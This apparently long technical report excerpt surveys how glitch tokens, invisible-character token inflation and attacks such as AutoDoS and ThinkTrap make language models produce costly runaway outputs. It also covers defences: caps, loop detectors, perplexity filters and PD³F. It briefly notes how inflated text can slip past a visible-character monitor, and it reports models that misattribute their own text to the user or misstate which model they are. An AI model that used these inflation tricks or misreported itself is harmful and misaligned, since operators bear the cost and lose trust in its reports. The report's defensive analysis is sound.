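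Filters also catch sequences found by search more easily. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, describes a test of a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable. The filter worked extremely well on an attack made of unreadable tokens and poorly on one in readable language. The attacks were meant to make the model follow hidden instructions in emails, not to lengthen its output, but the filter's result depends only on the wording. The filter can also reject harmless code, web addresses and mathematics, which are hard to predict.

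Liu and colleagues put this in general terms. They prove that a good detector makes fewer errors the more attack traffic differs from normal traffic, and that the difference has two parts:

total difference = difference in prompts + difference in responses

The first part is large for a meaningless token sequence but small for a plain request, so an operator has to rely mostly on the response. Filters can find invisible characters in a prompt, but they also miss a plain request to write those characters, because the request contains none.

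The operator's instructions are most useful against long outputs caused by style. The conciseness reminder shortens a role-play because the model can choose how much to write, but a request for brevity doesn't shorten an exact copy. An instruction to leave out invisible characters would probably work better there. The effect also varies by model. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for a brief answer shortened large models' responses by 60% and small models' by only 15%. But size isn't decisive, since BenchOverflow's reminder cut the benign answers of its three smallest models by 68 to 93%. Neither study tested such a request against token sequences found by search, some of which take the model out of the chat format.

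So the easiest choice for most attackers is to simply ask for a large amount of work. Tokenization is more useful where a service limits or monitors visible text. An ordinary English answer of 5,000 tokens has about 20,000 characters. With an invisible character between adjacent letters in each word, an answer of the same token length can show only about 2,800 letters, so a monitor that counts visible characters would classify it as short.

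## How the weaknesses are recorded across model families

BenchOverflow ran the same prompts on nine models, all from 2024 and 2025. For newer models, much of the evidence comes from vocabulary audits, security scanners, users' bug reports and provider notices. An audit can show that a model mishandles a token, and a bug report can show that an output ran on for thousands of tokens, but attributing the long output to the token requires a test that shows both.

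### Audits of the vocabulary

The GlitchPatch audit covers ten open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Tang and colleagues named each model, used greedy decoding with a fixed random seed, and required a repeated string to match byte for byte, so anyone with the same weights should get almost the same list of glitch tokens.

Such an audit can also establish a cause. One failing entry is "fortawesome", a name connected with an icon library. When a prompt contained it, the model described a game about building forts. The model described the icon library when a space in the middle of the name split it into normal tokens. GlitchPatch also got the right answer by changing only the tokens, without adding the space, so the token caused the failure. Because of its 64-token cap, the audit contains no information about long outputs.

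Researchers can't inspect the vectors of closed models. OpenAI's closed models are a partial exception, because its open GPT-oss models have the same o200k vocabulary as GPT-5. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the GPT-oss vectors to choose candidates and then tested them on GPT-5. About 936 entries had very short input vectors, mostly reserved tokens and rare bytes. Many spam phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites had some of the longest vectors. A ranking that treats only short vectors as suspicious, like one of Land and Bartolo's, would miss these phrases. A reader of the post objected that vector length depends on many factors and proves little by itself.

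The models' behavior is better evidence. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The meaning was nearly right, so the model had probably learned something about the token. Finke then asked GPT-5 and four related models to translate about 50 of the Chinese entries, four times each. Of the 49 entries in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, translated all of them correctly, so the phrases are not especially hard. These tests did not measure output length.

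DeepSeek's models have glitch tokens too. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) summarizes an exploration of their 128,000-token vocabulary that used a simple repetition test. The models mistook one token, "Name" with extra letters at the end, sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. They again failed to recognize a token but showed no sign of failing to stop.

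### What a security scanner tests

garak is an open-source scanner, supported by Nvidia, that sends a model test prompts and checks the outputs for known weaknesses. It has two glitch-token probes, one with a long list of strings and a faster one with 100 of them. Both put the strings into six differently worded requests to repeat them. Both are off by default, so a standard scan skips them.

The strings include SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan, and the documentation links to the 2023 blog post that made such tokens famous. According to the documentation, models that use the same tokenizer are unlikely to be able to repeat the strings. A model with a different tokenizer will split most of them into several ordinary tokens, so passing the test is little evidence about that model's own glitch tokens, which aren't on the list.

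garak gives the goal of the probes as making the model "fail to repeat a word", and length plays no part in this. If the check only looks for the string in the output, a model that repeated it 5,000 times would pass. The probes also carry the tag LLM05, which refers to a list of risks published by the security organization OWASP. In the 2025 edition of that list, the entry for excessive use of resources is LLM10, "Unbounded Consumption". An operator who runs only these probes has therefore not tested for long outputs.

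### Claude Opus 5 and unfinished documents

Tang and colleagues cite three user reports as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. Finke's post supports this for GPT-5, but the evidence for the other two models is weaker. For GPT-6, they cite a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". They don't describe the prompt, the token or the length. A repetition loop is not evidence of a glitch token, since models also loop on words they have learned well.

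The third report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), by a user called Hruss on the forum LessWrong, describes a short message that refers to text below it but ends with a dash and no further text. Claude Opus 5 often wrote the missing text itself, as if completing the user's prompt. When asked about this text, it claimed that the user had sent it.

Other users got very different results when they tried to reproduce this. One succeeded about 70% of the time after switching to the right kind of dash. Another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website, but then succeeded through the API. At a 70% success rate, the chance of 30 straight failures is about one in five quadrillion, so the two users can't have been testing the same setup. Some commenters thought that Anthropic had patched the website. One who had compared several accounts suspected that the fault could never occur on some of them, perhaps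 because Anthropic's servers handled them differently.

A blogger measured a related fault more carefully in Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5* (2026). The messages consisted only of marks from Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The blogger had Claude itself run 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's API. A series of 72 calls gave these mean output lengths:

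| Message | Mean output in tokens |
|---|---|
| Mark for a subheading | 1,849 |
| Long dividing line | 1,399 |
| Short dividing line | 1,326 |
| Dividing line that is one character too short | 96 |
| HTML dividing lines and several other marks | 84 to 223 |
| "hi" | 34 |

Each mean comes from only a few outputs, which vary widely in length. Ten identical calls with the short dividing line produced outputs of 17 to 4,867 tokens. All ten ended normally, so none was a stall.

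Further tests suggest that the model treated the marks as the beginning of a document and completed it. The model continued a word that was cut off inside a document header, but when ordinary prose was cut off mid-word, it replied in all 12 attempts that the message seemed incomplete. With a one-line system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) stating that it was chatting with a user, the model wrote no documents in 24 attempts. Without one, it wrote documents in 7 to 10 of every 12.

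Several different marks triggered the fault, an HTML line with the same meaning did not, and an instruction elsewhere in the prompt stopped it. These results are strong evidence against a glitch token as the cause. The model probably assigned the end token a low probability because the text read like an unfinished document.

In one output, the model got stuck after drafting a suitable two-sentence reply within the first 1,488 characters. It wrote line after line such as "Done", "Final" and "Ship". After more than 5,000 characters, it wrote that it was in a loop, and then it gave the reply.

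### Spam phrases in ChatGPT's titles

A different case from 2026 seems to involve both badly learned tokens and a failure to stop. Starting in August, ChatGPT sometimes ended conversation titles with a foreign word or a fragment of a Chinese gambling or pornography ad. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, traces similar strings to January, when they appeared in long sessions of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In February, a developer received gambling ads in place of a tool call, although the system prompt contained no such text and web search was off.

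The article proposes an explanation in two steps:

1. The model that writes the titles completes a title but fails to produce the end token. One faulty title included what looked like the model's private reasoning about the permitted number of words. Another ended in a row of symbols where the end token should have been.
2. The model must then write something else, and o200k offers it many spam phrases. A study that the article cites classed 68% of the four-character Chinese entries as advertising, and 98% of those with six or more characters.

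爱范儿 suggests that OpenAI removed most spam from the model's training data but not from the tokenizer's, so the model treats the spam tokens as meaningless and picks them when it has nothing sensible to write. But training gives unused tokens very low scores, so the model should rarely choose them. Finke found that GPT-5 could translate some of the spam phrases, so it had probably seen them in training, and this objection may not apply to them.

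A title's meaning may also affect which extra token the model generates. A title about filling in an education level ended with an Armenian word stem for "level", and one about happiness ended with a phrase about entertainment. If the model doesn't stop at the end of the title, a rare token related to the subject could score high enough to be chosen.

The explanation is plausible but is based on a small number of titles, and OpenAI has not published how it generates titles. If the explanation is correct, the missed stop causes the junk tokens. The excess was usually only a few words.

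### Doubled replies and endless loops

The most useful forum report on output length is in *Regression*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about replies that appear twice. One developer ran each model 30 times. GPT-5.5 repeated its whole reply in 20 runs and part of it in another six, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Normal replies took about 77 to 93 output tokens and doubled ones about 130 to 258, which shows that the model generated the second copy and it wasn't a display error.

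The developer also tried several instructions, with 15 runs for each:

| Instruction | Full repeats | Partial repeats | No repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| System prompt: output the reply exactly once | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Opening message: write it once, then stop | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The position of the instruction clearly mattered, although 15 runs are too few to show that the system prompt made things worse. Reducing the model's reasoning effort to "low" cut full repeats from 18 to 9 in 30 runs. The developer suspects a fault in OpenAI's servers, and nothing in the tests points to a particular token.

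Other users have reported much longer outputs, but in far less detail. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, a user of Nvidia's hosted version saw Kimi K2.6 repeat an exclamation mark until its context window of 256,000 tokens was full. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor counted roughly 1,000 tokens of "are" in Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning. A reply in the thread called this a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex.

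Users have reported similar problems with Google's models. In *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a Google employee describes using a coding tool that had Gemini 2.5 Pro read a folder of documents. The model typically repeated the same sentences until the employee stopped it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked well with the same tools and system prompt. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a user reported that Gemini 3 Flash repeated "end." until the tokens ran out. The user blamed an enforced output schema and reported solving the problem. That explanation is consistent with the way a grammar can block the end token.

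"Are", "end" and the exclamation mark are all very common, so poor training on these tokens is probably not the cause. The reports fit self-reinforcing repetition better, but they do not show what started it. In *Chatgpt 4.5 has bug where it generates infinite responses*, the model was asked for a letter and kept announcing one, in slightly different words each time, without writing it.

Software bugs can cause the same symptoms. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, lists several possible bugs, such as adding the whole reply to the text again after each step, reading the prediction from the wrong position, or combining a model with the wrong tokenizer. In *AntiGravity producing repeated hallucination loops and stopping execution after recent app update*, a user described outputs such as "hooks hooks hooks" after updating Google's coding tool. The user could not tell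 whether the cause was the update, the context limit or the connection.

Sometimes only the provider can find the cause of faulty output. In February 2024, ChatGPT gave many users nonsensical responses that could easily have looked like the result of a tokenizer fault. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the problem to low-level code that gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations, which made the model choose slightly wrong token numbers.

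### Disclosure to providers

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that they disclosed their findings on glitch tokens, which concerned safety rather than output length, to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Their attacks produced unsafe answers 96.36% of the time on average, and their repair method, GlitchEdit, cut that rate to 2.87%. They also found that glitch tokens could cause unsafe behavior across model families and tokenizers, and in both commercial and moderation systems. The abstract doesn't mention any replies from the providers.

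爱范儿 reports that OpenAI's support staff wrote on 25 July 2026 that they knew about the spam phrases and expected future model updates to solve the problem. By the autumn, the phrases had almost disappeared from answers and had become rarer in titles. The article does not connect OpenAI's response with the disclosure. According to the article, a lasting solution requires a clean vocabulary, which would mean retraining the model.

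### Why the records are hard to compare

The records differ in what they name and measure:

| Record | Models | Model and tokenizer named | Output cap stated | Length measured | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch audit | 10 open models | Both | 64 tokens | No | High, with fixed settings; code promised |
| Tests of spam tokens | GPT-5 and GPT-oss | Both | No | No | Code published; four attempts per token |
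| garak's probes | Any chat model | Chosen by the operator | Not in the probes | No | Fixed prompts, but results depend on the tokenizer |
| Markdown tests | Claude Opus 5 | Model only | Only in a sample call | Yes | Scripts and raw outputs published |
| Spam in titles | ChatGPT's title model | Tokenizer inferred, model unknown | No | No | No controlled test |
| Doubled replies | GPT-5.5 and two others | Models only | No | Yes | Run counts given; prompt offered on request |
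| Forum reports of loops | Kimi, Claude, Gemini, GPT | Usually the model only | Rarely | Rough estimates | Mostly no steps to reproduce |

Audits mostly establish the cause without measuring output length, while bug reports record the length without establishing the cause. Comparing output lengths with and without GlitchPatch would provide both, but this requires an open model. If the tokenizer is closed, outsiders can't be sure that a string is a single token, and if the API accepts only text, they can't control how the string is split.

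Closed systems also make length harder to measure. In the tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's API sometimes ended an output as a refusal and withheld text the model had already written. The usage record then showed 45 to 70 output tokens, but the user saw almost no text, so counting visible words would miss those tokens. Even the reported token counts depend on each model family's tokenizer.

The model's name can also be wrong. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to run on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee explained that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a user suspected that OpenAI was sending requests for GPT-5.6 to a weaker model but could not verify it. The same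 uncertainty applies to any report that identifies a model only by its on-screen label.

Providers can also change a model, its system prompt or the server software without notice. When a fault disappears, an outsider can't tell which change removed it, or whether it is still there but rare. If a prompt causes a loop once in 1,000 outputs, someone who tries it 30 times has a 3% chance of seeing the loop, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A report of a rare loop may therefore be correct even if a few attempts to reproduce it fail, though a single screenshot isn't enough to estimate how often the loop happens.

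## Output limits, loop detectors and other defenses

An operator can limit a long output without knowing what caused it. Before generation, the operator can check only the prompt. During generation, they can also monitor the output and stop it. Afterwards, they can only keep the result, discard it or try again.

### Checking the prompt

Unicode often allows several ways of writing the same text, and normalization converts them into one. One type, NFC, combines a letter and a separate accent into a single character if Unicode has one. A more aggressive type, NFKC, also replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. Both can reduce token inflation, but NFKC damages some text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25.

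Neither form removes zero-width joiners and similar invisible characters, so removing them takes a separate rule. Deleting all of them would split the family emoji into four people and misspell words in Persian and several Indian languages, where invisible characters control how letters join. Removing them only between Latin letters would do less harm. No cleaning rule catches a prompt that asks for such characters in plain language. At this stage, the operator can also replace glitch tokens, as GlitchPatch does, or add a reminder to be concise.

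Limits on prompt length should count tokens, because a prompt that looks short can contain many. However, a token limit is stricter for languages such as Santali that need more tokens for the same content. Many attack prompts, such as ThinkTrap's 20-token prompts, also fit within any reasonable limit. The ThinkTrap paper describes input limits, rate limits and token quotas as effective mainly against naive attacks that send many requests at once.

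Another option is a perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text, sometimes including harmless code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD³F*, measured the perplexity of ordinary requests and three kinds of attack. Several of them had also developed AutoDoS, the attack that expands a question into a huge request:

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
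| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Prompts found by gradient search | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| Prompts for a poisoned model | 249 | 287 | 197 |

A filter with a threshold of 100 would stop the last two kinds but not AutoDoS, whose prompts are easier to predict than ordinary ones. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) likewise concludes that such filters catch gibberish like Engorgio's prompts but miss natural text.

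Zhang and colleagues also tested using a model to judge whether a prompt or an output looked like an attack. On these three models, judging the prompt caught all the AutoDoS and gradient-search attacks but none of the poisoning attacks. Judging the output caught all the poisoning attacks but at most half of the AutoDoS ones.

### Caps and budgets

An output cap limits the cost of one request. For N requests with a cap of C tokens and a price of p per token, the highest possible cost is:

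cost = N × C × p

Li and colleagues give ten requests per minute as an example of a commercial rate limit, which allows 14,400 requests a day. At $10 per million output tokens, the highest possible costs are:

| Output cap | One request | One account, one day | 100 accounts, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 cent | $144 | $14,400 |
| 5,000 tokens | 5 cents | $720 | $72,000 |
| 16,384 tokens | 16 cents | $2,359 | $235,930 |

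Lowering the cap reduces each figure in proportion, but the total still grows with every request and account. A daily budget of $5 per account would limit 100 accounts to $500 a day regardless of the cap, but an attacker could exceed that total by opening more accounts.

Limiting simultaneous requests also works well. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, a 5,000-token output takes 100 seconds, so an account sending ten requests a minute has about 17 running at once. If the account can run only one at a time, it gets at most 4.32 million tokens a day, which cost $43.20 regardless of the cap on output length. Version 0.29.0 of vLLM, the serving program, added limits on the number of requests and tokens waiting in the queue (*v0.29.0*). These prevent a backlog, but the length of each output is still unknown in advance.

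A low cap also cuts off legitimate work. In the ExtendAttack experiments, Qwen3-32B used an average of 5,340 tokens, including reasoning, on ordinary programming tasks, so a 5,000-token cap would have cut off many of them. An unfinished program may be useless, and retrying can cost more than letting it finish. At one cent per 1,000 tokens, a program that needs 6,000 tokens costs 6 cents to finish, while three failed attempts at a 5,000-token cap cost 15 cents. vLLM lets operators set a separate budget for reasoning tokens, which limits hidden reasoning without shortening the visible answer.

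Agents need time limits because a poisoned agent can write a short command that waits for a day. But a time limit allows fewer tokens when the server is busy. A 60-second limit allows 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second but only 600 at 10. An attacker who slows the server can therefore cause other users' answers to time out.

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* proposes tracking each user's ratio of output tokens to input tokens, which would help against short prompts that produce long outputs. On GPT-5, the ratio was about 38 for ReasoningBomb's puzzles but only about 1.6 for AutoDoS, because its prompts are also long. A ten-token request for a 2,000-token story has a ratio of 200, so the operator should look for sustained high ratios rather than block single requests. Miao and colleagues report that their Chatter Attack, which makes models express self-doubt, remained effective under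 several mitigations.

### Stopping exact repeats

A loop detector can stop an output long before it reaches the cap. vLLM has included one since version 0.17.0, but it is off by default. The operator sets the shortest and longest pattern to look for and the number of repeats that should end the output.

vLLM's code compares the end of the output with the tokens just before it. If the operator asks for three repeats of a pattern of up to five tokens, this sequence ends the output:

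A B C A B C A B C

The check takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internal state. With a limit of four repeats, a 40-token loop ends after 160 tokens instead of continuing to the cap. But the check only catches exact repeats that directly follow one another. It misses a numbered list that keeps repeating "Volans" because the numbers change, and it misses doom looping because the wording changes. It can also stop legitimate repetition. With a limit of three repeats, it could cut off a list of ten zeros after the third. A higher limit makes this less likely but lets real loops run longer.

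LMDeploy, another serving program, takes a similar approach. A change merged in March 2026 forces a stop token once the number of repeated token sequences exceeds a threshold (grimoire (2026), in *support repetition ngram logits processor*).

Other methods try to prevent the loop while letting the answer continue. DRY lowers the score of any token that would extend a repeated sequence, with exceptions at "breakers", such as line breaks, so that normal formatting can repeat. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tested DRY on 24 structured prompts with 15 outputs each. Removing all the breakers eliminated the detected loops in both models, but the share of valid JSON fell from 31.1% to 17.8% on Qwen and from 26.7% to 11.1% on Llama. Ordinary repetition penalties have a similar side effect. Antidoom and weight edits change the model itself instead of using such rules.

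### Detecting loops from inside the model

In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a detector for loops whose wording changes slightly. In one of their examples, Llama 2 kept explaining how to create a database table, changing only the table's name each time. They call this behavior "recurrent generation" and count it only if the output reaches the cap.

An evolutionary search for examples tried prompts of eight tokens and capped outputs at 2,000 tokens. It found 2,388 prompts that caused loops in eight models. The search needed about three attempts per success on Gemma 2 2B and 1,137 on GPT-4o. Random prompts never caused a loop on GPT-4o in 5,000 attempts.

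The detector uses the neurons inside the model, each of which is either active or inactive at a given token. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of tokens, calculate the share of neurons that are in the same state. If 9 of 10 neurons match, the similarity is 0.9.
2. For each token, keep its highest similarity to any other token.
3. Once the output has 400 tokens, give these values to a small neural network, both in their original order and sorted by size.
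4. Stop the output if the network classifies it as a loop. Otherwise, check again after the next token.

The highest similarity stayed around 0.85 in normal text but rose above 0.95 in loops, because the model was repeating its earlier internal states. With the 400-token threshold, about 78% of the answers in a set of real ChatGPT conversations would end before the first check.

The team used 3,400 prompts, of which 1,200 caused loops, and kept a fifth of them for testing:

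| Model | Loops detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97.1% | 3.8% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.6% | 5.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 2.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Mean | 82.9% | 2.6% | 95.2% |

On Llama 2 13B, the detector missed half of the loops but was still 95.2% accurate, because most of the test outputs were normal. False alarms matter more when loops are rare. If 100 of 10,000 outputs loop, the detector's mean detection and false alarm rates would give 83 correct alarms and 256 false ones, so about three quarters of the stopped outputs would have been normal.

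The detector takes 0.36 milliseconds on average, while GPT-4o needs 14 to 25 milliseconds to generate a token. The detector requires access to the model's internal state, so a provider could run it on its own models, but an outside customer can't.

Other detectors try to predict repetition before it starts. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) averages the model's internal states over each sentence and raises an alarm when signs of an approaching loop accumulate. On two Phi-4 reasoning models, it detected 72 to 74% of loops an average of about 1,400 tokens in advance. But it raised false alarms on 26 to 28% of normal outputs, which is far too many for a rule that cuts off the answer whenever the alarm goes off.

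In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of normal outputs in a validation set, then measured when it raised its first alarm. A rule that only checks whether an output has reached the token cap separated loops from normal outputs almost perfectly, but by then the model had already generated all the tokens the cap allowed.

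Simple linear readouts of the model's internal state did better than six methods that used only the text or the model's confidence. Those six gave early warning little more often than random alarms did. On Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the readouts' first alarm usually came before the loop, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On Mistral 7B, it usually came after the loop had started.

Predicting a loop before it starts saves only slightly more tokens than detecting it soon after. Suppose a loop starts at token 1,000 and the output cap is 4,096 tokens. Stopping 100 tokens after the loop starts saves 2,996 tokens, and stopping 200 tokens before it starts saves 3,296. The main advantage of an early warning is that the service can steer the model or try another continuation before the loop damages the answer.

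### Raising the end token's score

PD³F, the defense of Zhang and colleagues, combines a queue with a gradual limit on output length. After each request, it compares the running time, memory, processor use and token counts with those of normal requests. It then adjusts the user's reputation score, S, and serves users with higher scores first. The score also sets a soft cap for the user's next output:

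soft cap = L_min + (S / S_start) × (L_max − L_min)

L_min is twice the average output length, and S_start is the score of a new user. If the average is 400 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a new user has a soft cap of 4,096 tokens. The cap falls to 2,448 when the user's score has halved and to 800 when it reaches zero. An attacker can therefore regain the full length by opening a new account.

An output may continue past its soft cap, but PD³F then changes the end token's score z at every step:

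z′ = d × (η − 1/k) × (z + γ × r)

Here k is the number of tokens past the soft cap, and r is how often the most frequent token has appeared since then. The average gap between the highest score and the end token's score is d, and the operator sets η and γ. Suppose the output is a ten-token loop, the next token in the loop has a score of 14, and the end token has a score of 4. With d = 10, η = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the result is:

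| Tokens past the soft cap | New score of the end token | Chance of stopping at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −32.8 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 11.7 | 9% |
| 300 | 13.8 | 44% |

With sampling, this output would almost certainly end within 200 tokens of the soft cap. Normal text would also end, but later, because it repeats commas and words like "the".

The printed formula is flawed because it makes stopping less likely just after the soft cap, as the first row shows. It can also lower the end token's score for much longer if that score starts below zero, since multiplying a negative number by 1.9 makes it more negative. The repetition penalty also depends on where zero happens to fall among the scores.

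The team tested PD³F on six models with a cap of 4,096 tokens, ten ordinary users and three kinds of attack. PD³F detected 98% of AutoDoS requests on average and nearly all requests from the other two attacks. In most cases, the server completed more than four times as many ordinary requests with PD³F as with a first-come, first-served queue in the same time. On two Llama models, the same work took 1.3 to 3.6 times as long without the end-token adjustment. But the server handled only one request at a time, a setting the team chose to make the defense as effective as possible.

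The paper uses "FPR" to mean the share of flagged requests that were actually ordinary, not the usual false-positive rate. This share was 4.9 to 6.6% on Mistral and below 1% on the other models, so the paper's conclusion that PD³F causes no false positives is too strong.

Calculating the scores and sorting the queue took less than a hundredth of a second per round, but the effect on total running time was sometimes much larger. Without an attack, Llama 70B took 67% longer than with the ordinary queue, while the other models ranged from 20% faster to 5% slower.

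PD³F's effect on answer quality is uncertain. Average scores on three benchmarks rose by ten percentage points for Llama 8B and fell by four for Mistral and Qwen 7B. With only 100 questions per benchmark, each score has a margin of error of about nine points. The questions also need only fairly short answers, so they are a weak test of whether PD³F would cut off a long report or program.

### Checking finished outputs

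An API normally reports why an output ended. When an output reaches its cap, OpenAI's chat interface gives the reason "length" and Anthropic's gives "max_tokens", according to NVIDIA's *Enum Finish Reason*. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* uses "MAX_TOKENS". These labels don't show whether the output was looping, and they are often missing when someone has saved only the text.

*Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, December 2026) presents checks for such saved text from models that convert scanned pages to text. On a November 2026 leaderboard, 19 of 26 of these models looped on at least one of 2,165 pages, and the worst looped on more than 6% of them. Given a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, OvisOCR2 wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times before it reached its cap of 16,384 tokens.

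The first check looks for a shared maximum. If several outputs in a batch have the same highest token count, that count is probably the cap. The second compares each output with a known cap. It allows a margin of eight tokens, because tokenizing saved text again doesn't always give the original count. The third compresses the last 500 characters and flags the output if they shrink to less than 30% of their size:

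| Check | Found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Shared maximum, server's token counts | 768 of 768 | 0 |
| Shared maximum, counts from saved text | 719 of 749 | 0 |
| Known cap | 721 of 749 | 0 |
| Compressed ending | 736 of 749 | 51 in about 40,000 normal pages |

The first check fails if only one output reached the cap, and it can give a false positive if two normal outputs tie for the longest. The second requires knowing the actual cap, which can be hard to find afterwards. Van Strien found it in the model's documentation for only 7 of 19 runs.

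Compression works because the program zlib replaces repeated text with short references to an earlier copy. The fox sentence and the blank line after it take 46 characters. In a 500-character ending, zlib stores them once and needs two references of about three bytes each for the other 454 characters. With six bytes of overhead, the total is:

46 + 2 × 3 + 6 = 58 bytes

58 / 500 = 0.116

This matches the ratio van Strien measured. Ordinary English prose of that length usually shrinks only to somewhat more than half its original size. Compressing the entire output would catch fewer loops, because a long correct passage may come before the repetition.

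The compression results are optimistic because van Strien chose the thresholds on the same pages. On a second set of 7,650 outputs, the check found 392 of 412 loops and raised 75 false flags. Of the 12 false flags he read, 11 were tables. The rows of dots between entries and page numbers in an index can also trigger the check. It can miss loops that count upward, because the numbers keep changing.

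An output that reaches the cap may simply have had more to say. On historical newspapers with a 16,384-token cap, 190 pages reached it, but fewer than half were loops. The others contained more text than the cap allowed. Using a token count and compression together helps to choose the remedy:

| Reached the cap | Ending compresses well | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Loop | Retry or use another model |
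| Yes | No | Long task, doom looping or a counting loop | Read the ending; raise the cap if the work was progressing |
| No | Yes | Table, index or a loop that ended | Check the content |
| No | No | Normal output | Keep it |
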